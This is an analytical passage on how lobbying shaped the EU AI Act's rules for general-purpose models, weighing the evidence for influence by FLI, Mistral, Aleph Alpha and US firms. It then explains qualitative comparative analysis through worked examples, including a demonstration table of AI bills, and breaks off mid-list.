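The European Commission's proposal for the AI Act, published on 21 April 2021, sorted AI systems by their intended use. Models that can do many different things did not fit this scheme, and the proposal set no separate duties for them. The Act that the EU adopted in 2024 requires developers of these general-purpose models to document them, and it places further duties on developers of the most powerful ones. The Future of Life Institute says it pressed for such a change from the start. Groups that monitor lobbying say that companies later got the rules weakened.

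Three institutions shaped the text. The Commission proposes a law, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, each adopt a position on it. A different government chairs the Council every six months and writes its drafts. Negotiators from all three institutions then settle their differences in closed meetings called trilogues.

| Date | Text | Treatment of general-purpose AI |
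|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposal | No separate rules |
| November 2021 | Slovenian presidency draft | Covered only when meant for, or built into, a regulated use |
| May 2022 | French presidency draft | Duties for developers |
| December 2022 | Council position | Some of the duties for high-risk systems, with details left to the Commission |
| June 2023 | Parliament position | Stricter duties for "foundation models", which can be adapted to many tasks |
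| November 2023 | French, German and Italian paper | Codes of conduct instead of binding rules |
| December 2023 | Deal between the institutions | Transparency duties, and more for models above a threshold of training compute |
| July 2025 | Code of Practice | A voluntary, detailed way to comply |

In a peer-reviewed analysis, *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) call these rules one of the most controversial subjects of the trilogues. Whether companies weakened them depends partly on which earlier text is used for comparison. The final Act is much stricter on general-purpose AI than the 2021 proposal but more lenient than Parliament's position. The day before Parliament's final vote, Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), with LobbyControl and the Observatoire des Multinationales, warned that one-sided influence had left general-purpose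 AI "largely exempted from the rules". That is an exaggeration even compared with Parliament's text, because binding duties remained.

### The Future of Life Institute and the French draft

The headline "France backs major FLI position" (Jones, 2022, in *FLI May 2022 Newsletter*) literally means only that France and the institute agreed. But Jones adds that the institute had advocated the change since the first draft of the Act, had just held a workshop on it and had published an article about it, which encourages readers to infer influence. A testable claim would be that the institute's proposals led the French presidency to put duties for developers into its draft of May 2022.

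The claim passes one hoop test, because the institute made its request before the French draft appeared. In March 2022, the Future of Life Institute's *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* proposed that developers of general-purpose systems meet the Act's standards on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and meet its other standards for high-risk systems "to the fullest extent possible". It also proposed that they assess foreseeable misuse, register their systems in an EU database and undergo an outside assessment before selling them.

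The French draft overlaps with part of this list. According to Jones, it required developers to maintain a risk management system and to show appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Jones doesn't mention registration or outside assessment. If France left those out, it adopted the institute's general idea and a few duties that the Act already set for high-risk systems. Anyone extending the Act to general-purpose AI would probably have started with the same duties.

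The definitions are more alike. The institute's proposal described systems that perform functions "such as image/speech recognition, audio/video generation" and several others. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems* reports that the French text referred to image and speech recognition, then audio and video. Such a close match could be a smoking gun, but the Slovenian presidency had written about general-purpose systems four months before the institute published its proposal. If the Slovenian draft contains the same list, the institute and France could both have copied it, and the match would not show that the institute influenced the French text.

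A similar question arises with the article numbers. The institute numbered its proposed article on developers' duties 4a. In May, Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) reported that France was considering moving the Slovenian article from 52a to 4a. France may have followed the institute, the institute may have heard about France's plan, or both may have thought that the rule belonged near the beginning of the law. Dated emails could show which of these happened.

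A second hoop test is whether the institute reached the people who wrote the draft. The activities in the newsletter don't show that it did. The workshop was for assistants in the European Parliament, while France was drafting for the Council. The article appeared around 31 May, but the member states had already discussed the French text on 17 May. The institute may also have met French officials or sent them its papers, so the test remains open.

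The institute's papers name others who wanted the change. They credit Axel Voss, a German conservative in Parliament, with suggesting a version of the definition in an earlier draft opinion. They also cite ALLAI, a responsible-AI organisation, which argued that leaving general-purpose systems out would put the whole compliance burden on the businesses using them. Several member states and parliamentary committees had also proposed changes. These acknowledgements are credible because they make the institute's role look smaller.

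The Berlin research and advocacy group KIRA also says it pushed for the Act to cover general-purpose AI as well as narrower systems, in Lobbyregister's *AI Act* (2024), an entry in the German parliament's lobbying register. Its description doesn't date that work, so an evaluator can't tell whether it came before the French draft or after the main decision. To show that it contributed, KIRA would have to supply the same kind of dated evidence as the Future of Life Institute.

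### What ChatGPT changed

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six months after the French draft, so the release can't explain why France added the duties. It probably doesn't explain the Council's position either, which ministers adopted on 6 December after officials had negotiated the text for months.

ChatGPT is a much better explanation for what followed. Gstrein and colleagues write that its popularity surprised EU legislators in 2023, and describe Parliament's June text as the first draft to take full account of such systems. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* dates Parliament's debate on general-purpose AI to the summer of 2022 but says ChatGPT intensified it. By March 2023, Parliament's two lead negotiators wanted to classify systems that write complex text without human oversight as high-risk. Voss had supported bringing general-purpose AI into the Act, but he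 objected that the high-risk category would then cover many activities that were "not risky at all".

If nobody had mentioned general-purpose AI in 2022, Parliament would probably have added rules for it in 2023 anyway. The institute may therefore have contributed to the early drafts but had little effect on whether the final Act included such rules. It could still have influenced their form, because negotiators in 2023 already had a text that put duties on developers.

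Gstrein and colleagues report another possible success for the institute. During the trilogues, it recommended that the category of general-purpose AI include foundation models and generative AI, and the final Act dropped the separate categories. But the Council had used "general-purpose AI" all along, and returning to its term also removed the category that carried Parliament's strictest duties. An industry lobbyist could therefore claim the same change as a victory. To prove its claim, either side would need evidence of who proposed the wording and why.

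### Why the figures are 86 and 78 per cent

Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, has published two figures for industry's share of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023. *Byte by byte*, published in November that year, counted 97 meetings, of which 84 (86.6 per cent) were with industry and trade associations, 12 with civil society and one with academia. The group's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* rounded the share down to 86 per cent, and an opinion article in Social Europe, *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, repeated that figure.

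The following March, Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) reported that 78 per cent of meetings in 2023 were with "corporate interests", but did not give the number of meetings or explain the change.

Both figures could be right. The first count can't cover the whole year, because the group published it in November. Eleven more meetings by the end of December, none with industry, would have brought the share down to 78 per cent. So would thirty more, half of them with industry. The group may instead have changed its categories. Reclassifying eight of the original 84 industry meetings would also give 78 per cent. Until the group publishes the second list, a careful writer would cite 84 of 97 meetings for the part of 2023 that the first count covers, and would not present 78 per cent as a correction.

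Either figure is good evidence that industry had far more access than civil society, but not that industry got what it wanted. *Byte by byte* also counted meetings that members of Parliament registered, using data from 12 October 2023. Industry and trade associations had 185 of the 277 meetings on AI that year. Meetings peaked at 67 in March, when Parliament's negotiators were proposing to treat much general-purpose AI as high-risk.

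Three months later Parliament adopted its position, which observers have interpreted in opposite ways. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the lobbying appeared to succeed, because Parliament no longer treated all general-purpose AI as high-risk. But the position created new duties for foundation models, which made it stricter than the Council's text. The lobbying therefore looks effective if the evaluator compares Parliament's position with the March proposal, but not with the Council's text.

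### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and their governments

According to Gstrein and colleagues, France, Germany, Italy and Spain challenged Parliament's position in the autumn of 2023. Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023), an article by a critic of the industry, reports that negotiations stalled on 10 November because France, Germany and Italy refused tighter rules for foundation models. The three then proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the December deal removed several of Parliament's requirements, including checks on fundamental rights.

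The governments' opposition very probably helped weaken the rules. The governments had enough votes to endanger the law, and the negotiators were trying to finish before the European elections of June 2024. But the final Act still contains binding rules, which the governments had asked to replace with codes of conduct.

It is harder to establish why the governments took this position. France had itself proposed duties for developers in 2022. By late 2023 it had a promising AI company of its own, Mistral AI, founded that spring, and Germany had Aleph Alpha. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) claims that lobbying by these two start-ups "tipped the scales".

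Aleph Alpha's and Mistral's access to their governments is well documented. Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with members of the German government between June and November 2023, one of them with the chancellor. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, also attended a cabinet retreat that August. Mistral's adviser and lobbyist Cédric O had been France's minister for digital affairs, and the company's representatives dined with President Macron. O told a conference in 2022 that Europe needed more regulation, but after joining Mistral he argued that the proposed rules would in effect prohibit European language models.

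These contacts came before the November paper, so the claim passes the hoop test on timing. It also passes on content. In lobbying papers obtained by LobbyControl, Aleph Alpha argued that the law should regulate uses of AI, not the models, and the German government took a similar position. But Microsoft had told the Commission in March 2023 that regulation should focus on applications, and OpenAI had made the same argument before releasing ChatGPT. The Commission's original proposal also regulated uses. German officials could have taken the argument from any of these sources.

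Stanislas Polu, the founder of another French start-up, Dust, wrote after the dinner with Macron that, for the first time in his life, he had said something and heard the head of state make an announcement based on it a week later. This is good evidence that Macron listened to founders, but Polu doesn't work for Mistral and his message doesn't mention the AI Act. Smoking-gun evidence would be a note in which a French or German official cites a start-up's request as the reason for opposing the rules, or a draft of the joint paper with a company's edits.

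Both founders were content with the result. Arthur Mensch of Mistral called the final Act "perfectly manageable", and Andrulis credited "a lot of work" with improving it at the end, without saying whose. These remarks show that the companies could accept the law, but not that either company changed it, and the founders may also have wanted to reassure investors. In July 2025, Mistral was among 44 companies whose chief executives asked the Commission to delay the Act for two years, saying that unclear and overlapping rules would discourage investment, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

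The main rival explanation is that the governments wanted a national AI industry for their own reasons. In April 2023, before the 12 meetings with Aleph Alpha, an internal memo at the German economy ministry recommended making the ministry "visible" in AI because the subject was attracting so much press coverage. The minister, Robert Habeck, later said that Europe's competitiveness depended on developing AI in Europe. A government with these aims might have resisted strict rules even if no founder had asked it to. But ministers had few European developers to consult, so the two companies' warnings may have persuaded them that the rules threatened those aims. The start-ups probably strengthened their governments' opposition, but nobody has shown that they caused it.

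Both sides also claimed to be protecting small businesses. An open letter from 150 European companies warned of disproportionate costs for firms that develop or use foundation models. The Future of Life Institute had argued in 2022 that regulating the developers would lighten the burden on hundreds of companies that build on their models. In December 2023, the Verfassungsblog critic warned that the three governments' proposal would shift costs from the developers to thousands of smaller firms and other users. The dispute is about who can check a model at the lowest cost, since developers know how they trained it and the businesses using it know what they will use it for.

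In January 2024, when the German government was hesitating to approve the deal on the AI Act, the industry association KI Bundesverband (2024) criticised the Act's definition of AI but warned that a collapse of the deal might do more damage by leaving companies in uncertainty for months. An evaluator who treats "industry" as a single actor with a single aim would miss this mixed position.

### What the American companies asked for

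In December 2023, Corporate Europe Observatory blamed the three governments' resistance on "Big Tech's intense lobbying". Google, Microsoft and Meta did lobby member states, and Corporate Europe Observatory published their position papers, which it had obtained from the Swedish government through freedom-of-information requests. These papers allow a better test than the meeting counts because an evaluator can compare their specific requests with the final Act.

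| Request during the trilogues | Company | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Reject a special tier for the most advanced models | Google | Has such a tier, based on training compute |
| Remove the duty to disclose copyrighted training data | Google, Microsoft, Meta | Requires a public summary of training content |
| Limit transparency to images, audio and video, or to deepfakes | Microsoft, Google | Also requires chatbots to make clear that they are AI |
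| Remove references to independent experts | Microsoft | Doesn't oblige developers to use outside testers |
| Exempt models that are not on the market | Microsoft | Exempts models used only for research, development or prototyping before release |
| Replace "environmental impact" with "energy efficiency" | Microsoft | Requires developers to document energy consumption |

The companies failed to get the first three changes and got something close to the last three, which fits poorly with the claim that they dictated the rules. The partial successes do not prove influence either, because others wanted some of the same changes. The American government, for example, suggested that experts checking foundation models need only be "sufficiently" independent.

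Microsoft's apparent success may also overstate its influence. In a paper dated 13 October, it argued for rules that covered only the most capable models. Four days later, the press reported that negotiators were considering a special tier for such models. Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that Microsoft had inside knowledge, which is plausible. But if Microsoft adjusted its request to fit what negotiators were already planning, the later match between its request and the law is weak evidence of its influence.

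The start-ups and the American companies may also have worked together. In February 2024, two months after the deal, Microsoft and Mistral announced a partnership that included a €15 million investment. MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* reports that the companies were negotiating while Mistral lobbied for looser rules. Green members of Parliament asked the Commission to find out whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft.

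The accusation passes a hoop test, since the timing overlaps. But Mistral had strong reasons of its own to oppose the rules, so it would probably have lobbied the same way without Microsoft. A message in which Microsoft asked Mistral to lobby, or made the investment depend on it, would be a smoking gun, but none is public.

People involved in the negotiations told the journalist Luca Bertuzzi that the American companies had eased off towards the end because Mistral was doing their "dirty work". If so, Mistral could have contributed to the weaker rules without making much difference to the outcome, because the Americans might have pushed harder if Mistral had stayed silent.

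### An undergraduate thesis as an example of process tracing

In *通用人工智能监管决策研究*, an undergraduate thesis at Peking University, 王 (2025) uses process tracing to investigate why the EU's approach to general-purpose AI softened after June 2023. 王 compares successive drafts of the rules with companies' position papers and tests three explanations for the start-ups' apparent success: exclusive access to their governments, different arguments or tactics, and more credible technical information.

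The thesis's best step is to rule out an explanation by comparison. The start-ups and the American companies both warned that regulation would harm European competitiveness, and both combined private meetings with public threats. Such similar arguments and tactics can't easily explain why one group did better than the other. The evidence in the thesis better supports exclusive access as the explanation.

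The thesis also shows how process tracing can go wrong. All three of its hypotheses are about why the start-ups' lobbying worked, so none of them tests whether the governments would have changed course without it. The thesis also treats the scarcity of public records of American companies lobbying national governments as a sign that those companies had less access. But national records are incomplete, and the papers from Sweden show that Google, Microsoft and Meta did approach member states.

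王's thesis also misreads a change in the threshold above which models face extra duties. It reports that the Commission and Parliament first suggested 10^26 operations and that the final deal lowered this to 10^25, which it describes as a further retreat from strict regulation. But a lower threshold covers more models, so the change brought the text closer to what Parliament wanted. The thesis also describes the threshold as operations per second, whereas the Act counts all the operations used in training.

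According to the thesis, a 2025 article by Francesca Palmiotto in the European Journal of Risk Regulation traced the protection of fundamental rights through successive drafts of the Act and found that the final version protected them less well than expected. The article covers how the text changed and how the institutions' preferences differed. An evaluator would still need private documents to attribute a change to a particular company or campaign.

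### The Code of Practice

The Act left much of the detail to a Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply. Independent experts wrote three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, taking comments from companies, researchers and civil society. The Commission published the final version in July 2025.

In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, written with LobbyControl, accused large technology companies of weakening the Code. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants to water down ambitions* quotes its finding that the companies "enjoyed structural advantages from early on in the process". That finding is about access, and the report appeared three months before the final Code, so it can't show how much the companies eventually gained.

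To test the effect, an evaluator would follow one provision through all the drafts, and the one on discrimination is a good candidate. The second draft listed large-scale illegal discrimination among the risks that developers of the most powerful models had to assess, and the third moved it to a list of additional risks to consider. If companies weakened this provision, we would expect at least one to have asked for the change before March 2025. The evaluator would need the submissions on the second draft, including those the companies haven't published, and the drafters' notes on why they made the change.

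The drafters might have had their own reasons for the change. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable models, and a lawyer could argue that discrimination doesn't qualify because less capable systems discriminate too. The claim of company influence would fail if the notes recorded this reason and no company had asked for the change. It would be much stronger if the drafters had adopted a company's unusual wording after receiving its comments. A safety group that says it won a requirement for outside evaluation would likewise need a dated request, a later change in the text, and some sign that the drafters used its submission.

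### Lobbying over enforcement

The rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, a month after the 44 chief executives asked for a delay, so their letter did not delay this part of the Act. That October, *OpenAI, xAI, Mistral get a shot across the bows* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that a Dutch privacy investigation into chatbots' election advice appeared to have exposed early violations by all three companies. The Commission could not begin enforcing these rules until August 2026, so it is too early to judge whether lobbying has affected enforcement.

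Lobbying has also moved to the national laws that put the Act into practice. Corporate Europe Observatory reported in March 2024 that the responsible German ministry had promised a low-bureaucracy and innovation-friendly solution. Lobbyregister's *Einführung eines praxistauglichen Durchführungsgesetzes zum AI Act* (2024) records that Aleph Alpha asked for little bureaucracy three months later. In August 2026, Mistral registered its aim for the German law in Lobbyregister's *Nationale Umsetzung AI Act* (2026), asking for implementation with little bureaucracy that is friendly to innovation. If the German government adopts that phrase, this would not show that Mistral supplied it. The companies may have been repeating the ministry's language, or all three may have used a stock phrase of German politics.

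### How far the evidence supports each claim

Campaigners could also claim credit for the December 2023 deal, which kept binding rules for foundation models. Verfassungsblog's critic reports that AI experts wrote to the German government on 28 November, warning that dropping these models from the Act would be a "historic failure". But Parliament's negotiators had already walked out of a meeting over the issue, so they may not have needed the experts' help.

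In this table, "low" means that the public evidence is weak, not that the claim is false.

| Claim | Best evidence | Strongest rival | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Future of Life Institute helped put developers' duties into the French draft | Earlier proposals that partly match it | Voss, ALLAI and member states were pressing for similar changes | Low to moderate |
| The final Act has general-purpose AI rules because of the institute | Such rules were in the drafts before ChatGPT | Parliament would have added them after ChatGPT | Low |
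| France, Germany and Italy got Parliament's rules weakened | Their joint opposition, followed by a deal with fewer duties | Negotiators would have softened the rules anyway to finish before the elections | High |
| Mistral and Aleph Alpha strengthened their governments' opposition | Top-level meetings before November 2023 | The governments already wanted to protect a national industry | Moderate |
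| American companies got the rules weakened in late 2023 | Three written requests that partly match the Act | The three governments' opposition | Low to moderate |
| Mistral lobbied as a front for Microsoft | Partnership talks during the lobbying | Mistral was acting in its own interest | Low |
| Experts' warnings saved the binding rules | A letter to Germany before the deal | Parliament was already insisting on them | Low |
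| Large technology companies weakened the Code of Practice | Better access to the drafting process | The drafters made the changes for legal reasons | Low until someone compares drafts and submissions |

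## Comparing many AI bills with qualitative comparative analysis

Process tracing can show how one bill became law. A funder planning the next campaign also wants to know what successful bills have in common, and whether the failed ones lacked it. Qualitative comparative analysis (QCA), which the sociologist Charles Ragin introduced in 1987, is a method for looking for such patterns across a set of cases. Researchers mostly use it when they have too many cases to compare by eye and too few for ordinary statistics.

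### Necessary and sufficient conditions

A condition is necessary if the outcome never occurs without it, and sufficient if the outcome always occurs with it. Siewert (2014) explains the difference with American presidents. Unified government, in which the president's party also controls Congress, would be necessary if presidents never won major laws without it, and sufficient if they always won them with it. A sponsor is necessary for a bill to become law but not sufficient, because every bill needs one and most sponsored bills fail to pass.

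QCA usually finds combinations of conditions. It might show that AI bills pass when they are narrow and a large developer supports them, or when they follow a public scandal. Each part of such a combination is an INUS condition, like the short-circuit in Mackie's house fire. The list of steps in Befani's *Qualitative Comparative Analysis (QCA)* (2016) ends with an INUS analysis. The method also allows the reasons for failure to differ from the reasons for success. A developer's endorsement may help one bill pass, for example, while another fails only because the session ended.

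### The steps

1. Choose the cases. For 2025 alone, Foundation for American Innovation's *The AI Patchwork Emerges* (2026) speaks of over 1,000 state bills related to AI, most of them harmless, while Gluck, Do and Rice (2025), in *The State of State AI*, followed 210. An evaluator who mixes bills to set up study committees with bills to regulate developers will learn mainly that study committees are easy to create.
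2. Define the outcome. "Became law" is simple, but it gives a gutted bill the same score as an intact one.
3. Score the conditions, a step called calibration. In crisp-set QCA every score is 0 or 1. Fuzzy-set QCA also allows scores in between, for cases that only partly fit. The evaluator must justify and record each threshold, as TASO's *Qualitative Comparative Analysis* advises.
4. Build a truth table, with one row for every possible combination of conditions, and note which cases fall into each row and how they turned out.
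5. Simplify the table. If two rows have the same outcome and differ in only one condition, that condition is redundant and the evaluator drops it, according to *Mixed Methods and Cross-Cutting Approaches*. Software repeats this until nothing more drops out.
6. Return to the cases. The evaluator checks whether the recipe describes what happened in a typical case, and looks for a missing condition in the cases that don't fit.

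The last step is the easiest to skip, but a recipe only identifies things that occurred together. Showing that one led to another requires evidence from inside a case.

### Consistency and coverage by hand

Real cases seldom fit a recipe perfectly, so researchers use two scores. Consistency shows how nearly a condition, or a combination of conditions, is sufficient. Coverage shows how much of the outcome it accounts for. With crisp scores, as Ragin (2024) explains, consistency is just the share of cases with the condition that also have the outcome. With fuzzy scores, where x is a case's score on the condition and y its score on the outcome, the formulas are:

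consistency = sum of min(x, y) ÷ sum of x

coverage = sum of min(x, y) ÷ sum of y

The expression min(x, y) means the smaller of the two scores. Take five invented bills, with x for the strength of developer support and y for how much of the original bill became law:

| Bill | x | y | min(x, y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
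| E | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Total | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.1 |

Consistency is 2.1 ÷ 2.5, or 0.84, and coverage is 2.1 ÷ 2.8, or 0.75. If support were perfectly sufficient, no bill would score higher on support than on success. Bill A scores 0.1 higher and bill C 0.3 higher, and this total excess of 0.4 brings consistency below 1. Bill D lowers coverage because it partly succeeded with little support, so its success needs another explanation.

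Researchers often accept a combination as sufficient if its consistency is at least 0.75 or 0.8, so 0.84 passes. If the evaluator had instead used crisp scores, counting anything above 0.5 as 1, bills A, B and C would all have support but only two of them, A and B, would have succeeded, and consistency would be 0.67. Rohlfing (2020) shows that the choice between crisp and fuzzy scores can change the verdict in either direction. A single disputed score can also change it. If a second coder gave bill C 0.8 for support instead of 0.6, the fuzzy consistency would fall to 2.1 ÷ 2.7, or 0.78, which is below the 0.8 threshold.

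### What Oxfam's campaigns had in common

*Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach in new political contexts*, by Shephard, Ellersiek and colleagues, uses fuzzy-set QCA to compare 24 independent reviews that Oxfam commissioned of its attempts to influence policy in 20 countries. Fifteen of the reviews had enough information on whether policy changed, and in eight of those it did.

The researchers scored each campaign on five conditions: a prominent role for Oxfam, use of a window of opportunity such as an election, work at several levels of government, an insider strategy of cooperating with officials, and an outsider strategy of public pressure. Most scores could be 0, 0.25, 0.75 or 1. A campaign got 0.25 for insider strategy if the review mentioned one only in passing, and 1 if cooperation with officials was prominent.

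No campaign changed policy without some insider strategy, but an insider strategy alone wasn't enough. Two combinations of conditions were sufficient for policy change. In one, local partners led the work, used insider contacts, seized an opportunity and targeted several levels of government. In the other, local partners led and combined insider with outsider tactics. Together, the two combinations had a consistency of 0.95 and a coverage of 0.56.

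The coverage means the recipes leave almost half of the success unexplained, and each recipe describes only two cases. The finding about insiders is less fragile, though not very surprising, since it is hard to change a policy without talking to anyone in government. A case counted as successful only if the campaigners had contributed to the change, and the analysis relied on earlier reviews, most of which used process tracing, to establish that. It could therefore identify which conditions accompanied effective campaigns, but could not test whether the campaigns were effective.

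### How Swiss cantons won federal sites

In *What makes a good lobbyist for the government?*, Freiburghaus applied crisp-set QCA to lobbying by Switzerland's regional governments, the cantons, over where the federal government puts courts, army sites, asylum centres and innovation parks. A canton counted as successful if the decision matched its stated preference. The five conditions were whether the canton faced pressure from within, acted early, formed a coalition with other cantons, used both formal and informal channels, and shared exclusive information.

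No single condition was necessary for success, and five combinations of conditions led to it. In the most common combination, a canton that nobody had pressed to act formed a coalition and supplied information that federal officials lacked. All seven cases with this combination succeeded. For example, Ticino and St. Gallen sought allies, especially populous Zurich, and sent members of parliament detailed building plans for the new federal courts they hoped to host.

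Because Freiburghaus published the whole truth table, readers can check how much the recipes depend on particular cases. One row contains Vaud, Neuchâtel, Fribourg, Geneva and St. Gallen. Four of the five attempts succeeded, so the row's consistency is 0.8. If one more had failed, it would have been 0.6, and the recipes would probably have changed. The first four cantons had also lobbied together for an innovation park, so they aren't four independent cases.

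Readers can also recalculate the scores for necessity. In the truth table, 14 of the 19 successes (0.74) involved a coalition, but the article's table of necessary conditions gives 0.80. The two tables may use different sets of cases. Both figures are below the usual threshold of 0.9, so they support her conclusion that a coalition was not a necessary condition.

Her measure of success is preference attainment, so a canton that would have won its courthouse without lobbying still counts as a success.

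### Eight AI bills as a demonstration

The next table is only a demonstration of how an evaluator would set up a QCA of AI bills. It covers eight well-known bills, chosen partly because people already argue about them, so it can't show what makes AI bills pass.

The cases are bills that would have imposed duties on AI developers. That excludes California's SB 813, which in its 2025 form offered developers legal protection if they volunteered for certification by private bodies. A bill scores 1 for narrow scope if its main duties fall only on developers of very large models, and 1 for developer support if a frontier developer publicly backed it before the final decision. It scores 1 for organised opposition if trade associations or several companies fought the bill or one of its main provisions, and 1 for an earlier model law if it follows the text or design of an AI law already enacted elsewhere.

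| Bill | Narrow scope | Developer support | Organised opposition | Earlier model law | Became law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's AIDA (2022) | 0 | – | – | 0 | 0 |
| Colorado's SB 24-205 (2024) | 0 | – | – | 0 | 1 |
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | 1 | ? | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act (2024) | 0 | – | – | ? | 1 |
| Virginia's HB 2094 (2025) | 0 | – | – | 1 | 0 |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
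| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | 1 | – | – | 1 | 1 |
| Illinois's SB 315 (2026) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A dash marks a score that an evaluator shouldn't enter without letters or lobbying records, and a question mark marks a score that depends on a debatable judgement.

Illinois has the best-documented row. Its law requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours and, from 2028, undergo annual outside audits. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic supported the bill, that it mirrors the laws of California and New York, and that TechNet, an industry coalition, objected to the audits. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reports that OpenAI also endorsed it, and gives the training threshold of more than 10^26 operations that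 makes all three state laws narrow.

Colorado's Act, by contrast, covers "high-risk" systems used in decisions in areas such as jobs, housing and credit. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* calls it the first comprehensive AI governance law in the United States, so it had no American model. Virginia's HB 2094 resembled Colorado's law and also regulated high-risk systems, but the governor vetoed it. Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) would have regulated "high-impact" systems but lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) describes South Korea's law as comprehensive. Its drafters could have followed the EU's AI Act, but researchers could disagree about whether they followed it closely enough for the law to score 1.

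QCA requires a score for every condition in each case, so a first attempt can use only two conditions, narrow scope and an earlier model law. South Korea is excluded because it is missing a score.

| Narrow scope | Earlier model law | Bills | Became law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | RAISE Act, SB 315 | 2 of 2 |
| 1 | 0 | SB 1047, SB 53 | 1 of 2 |
| 0 | 1 | HB 2094 | 0 of 1 |
| 0 | 0 | AIDA, Colorado | 1 of 2 |

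Only the first row is consistent with success, so the recipe is a narrow bill that follows an earlier law. Its consistency is 1.00, and its coverage is 0.50 because it accounts for two of the four laws.

That result is much weaker than it looks. If chance alone had decided which four of the seven bills passed, both bills in the first row would still have become law 29 per cent of the time. The RAISE Act's score is also debatable. New York's legislature passed the bill in June 2025, before California had enacted anything to copy, and California's text was added only in amendments agreed before the governor signed the bill that December. An evaluator who scored the June version would move the bill to the second row, leaving Illinois's bill as the only case that supports the recipe.

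Adding a failed bill could weaken the result more. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* lists 2026 proposals on catastrophic risk in Massachusetts, Michigan, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah, and reports that Massachusetts's S. 2630 reproduces the text adopted in California. If S. 2630 died, including it would give the first row two successes out of three, a consistency of 0.67. The table also overrepresents successful bills. Five of its eight bills became law, whereas UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle* counts 175 laws among 1,116 AI-related state bills from 2020 to 2025, or about 16 per cent.

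### One score that reverses the answer

The second and fourth rows are contradictory because each contains bills with the same scores but different outcomes. This usually means that a condition is missing. Developer support is an obvious candidate for the two Californian bills.

SB 53 and SB 315 have scores on all four conditions. They differ only in whether an earlier model law existed, so the simplification rule removes that condition and leaves a recipe of narrow scope, developer support and organised opposition. Opposition is included only because both bills faced it, which is not evidence that a campaign would benefit from seeking opponents.

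The evaluator then needs a score for SB 1047. OpenAI and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic wrote to the governor in August 2024 that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not endorse it. Elon Musk, who owned xAI, posted that California should probably pass it.

If none of this counts as developer support, SB 1047 scores 0 for that condition. It then differs from SB 53 only in lacking it, and developer support alone is the simplest recipe that separates the two laws from the failed bill.

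If Musk's post counts as developer backing, SB 1047 scores 1 and falls in the same row as SB 53. The two bills had opposite outcomes, so the row becomes contradictory. The only consistent row left is Illinois's, and the simplest condition that distinguishes it is the earlier model law. One coder's reading of a single social media post therefore changes the answer from "find a developer to back the bill" to "copy a law that already exists".

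In every QCA of a few bills, the evaluator should therefore change each doubtful score in turn and report which recipes still hold. It also helps to have a second person score the cases without knowing the outcome, but this is difficult because descriptions written after the event reveal it. *GPS-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models analyse AI policy, had to ask models to predict passage from a bill's title alone because the prepared summaries revealed the outcome of most American bills. Coders should work from committee papers and letters that predate the vote.

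### Empty rows

Four yes-or-no conditions make a table of 16 rows, one for each combination, and six make 64. The three bills just compared fill two or three of the 16 rows. Shephard and colleagues had 15 cases of attempted policy change for 32 rows, so at least 17 rows were empty. Freiburghaus, whose cases fill 18 of 32 rows, cites a textbook estimate that about 99 per cent of applied QCAs have rows without enough cases.

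Software can treat these rows in three ways. The conservative solution uses no assumptions about their outcomes, so it produces longer recipes. The parsimonious solution uses whatever assumed outcomes make the recipe shorter. In the example above, developer support alone is sufficient only if bills would also pass in six combinations nobody has observed, including a broad bill that developers support. An intermediate solution uses only assumptions that the researcher considers plausible beforehand, such as that a window of opportunity helps a bill pass.

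Specialists disagree about which solution to trust. Freiburghaus relied on the parsimonious one, and Shephard and colleagues on the intermediate one. An evaluator can begin with three or four conditions chosen for a reason, then publish all three solutions and list the filled rows. A recipe that appears only in the parsimonious solution depends partly on assumptions about bills that don't exist. For larger studies, Elliot's *Fuzzy Set Qualitative Comparative Analysis* also suggests treating rows with only one or two cases as empty. By that standard, every row in the demonstration would count as empty.

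Conditions may also influence one another. OpenAI praised the Illinois bill partly because three states with similar laws were starting to form a de facto national framework. If the earlier laws led OpenAI to support the bill, then "developer support" and "earlier model law" are successive steps in one process, and a truth table can't show their order.

### Studies of hundreds of state bills

*Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), a QCA for the Brookings Institution, covers 386 bills in all 50 states up to October 2025. Its six conditions are income per head, success in reducing poverty, an educated and technical workforce, the business environment, the governor's party and how the state votes.

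So few bills had passed that the researchers analysed why bills don't pass. They found four routes to that result:

- a weak business environment;
- a workforce with little technical education;
- high income combined with a Democratic-leaning electorate;
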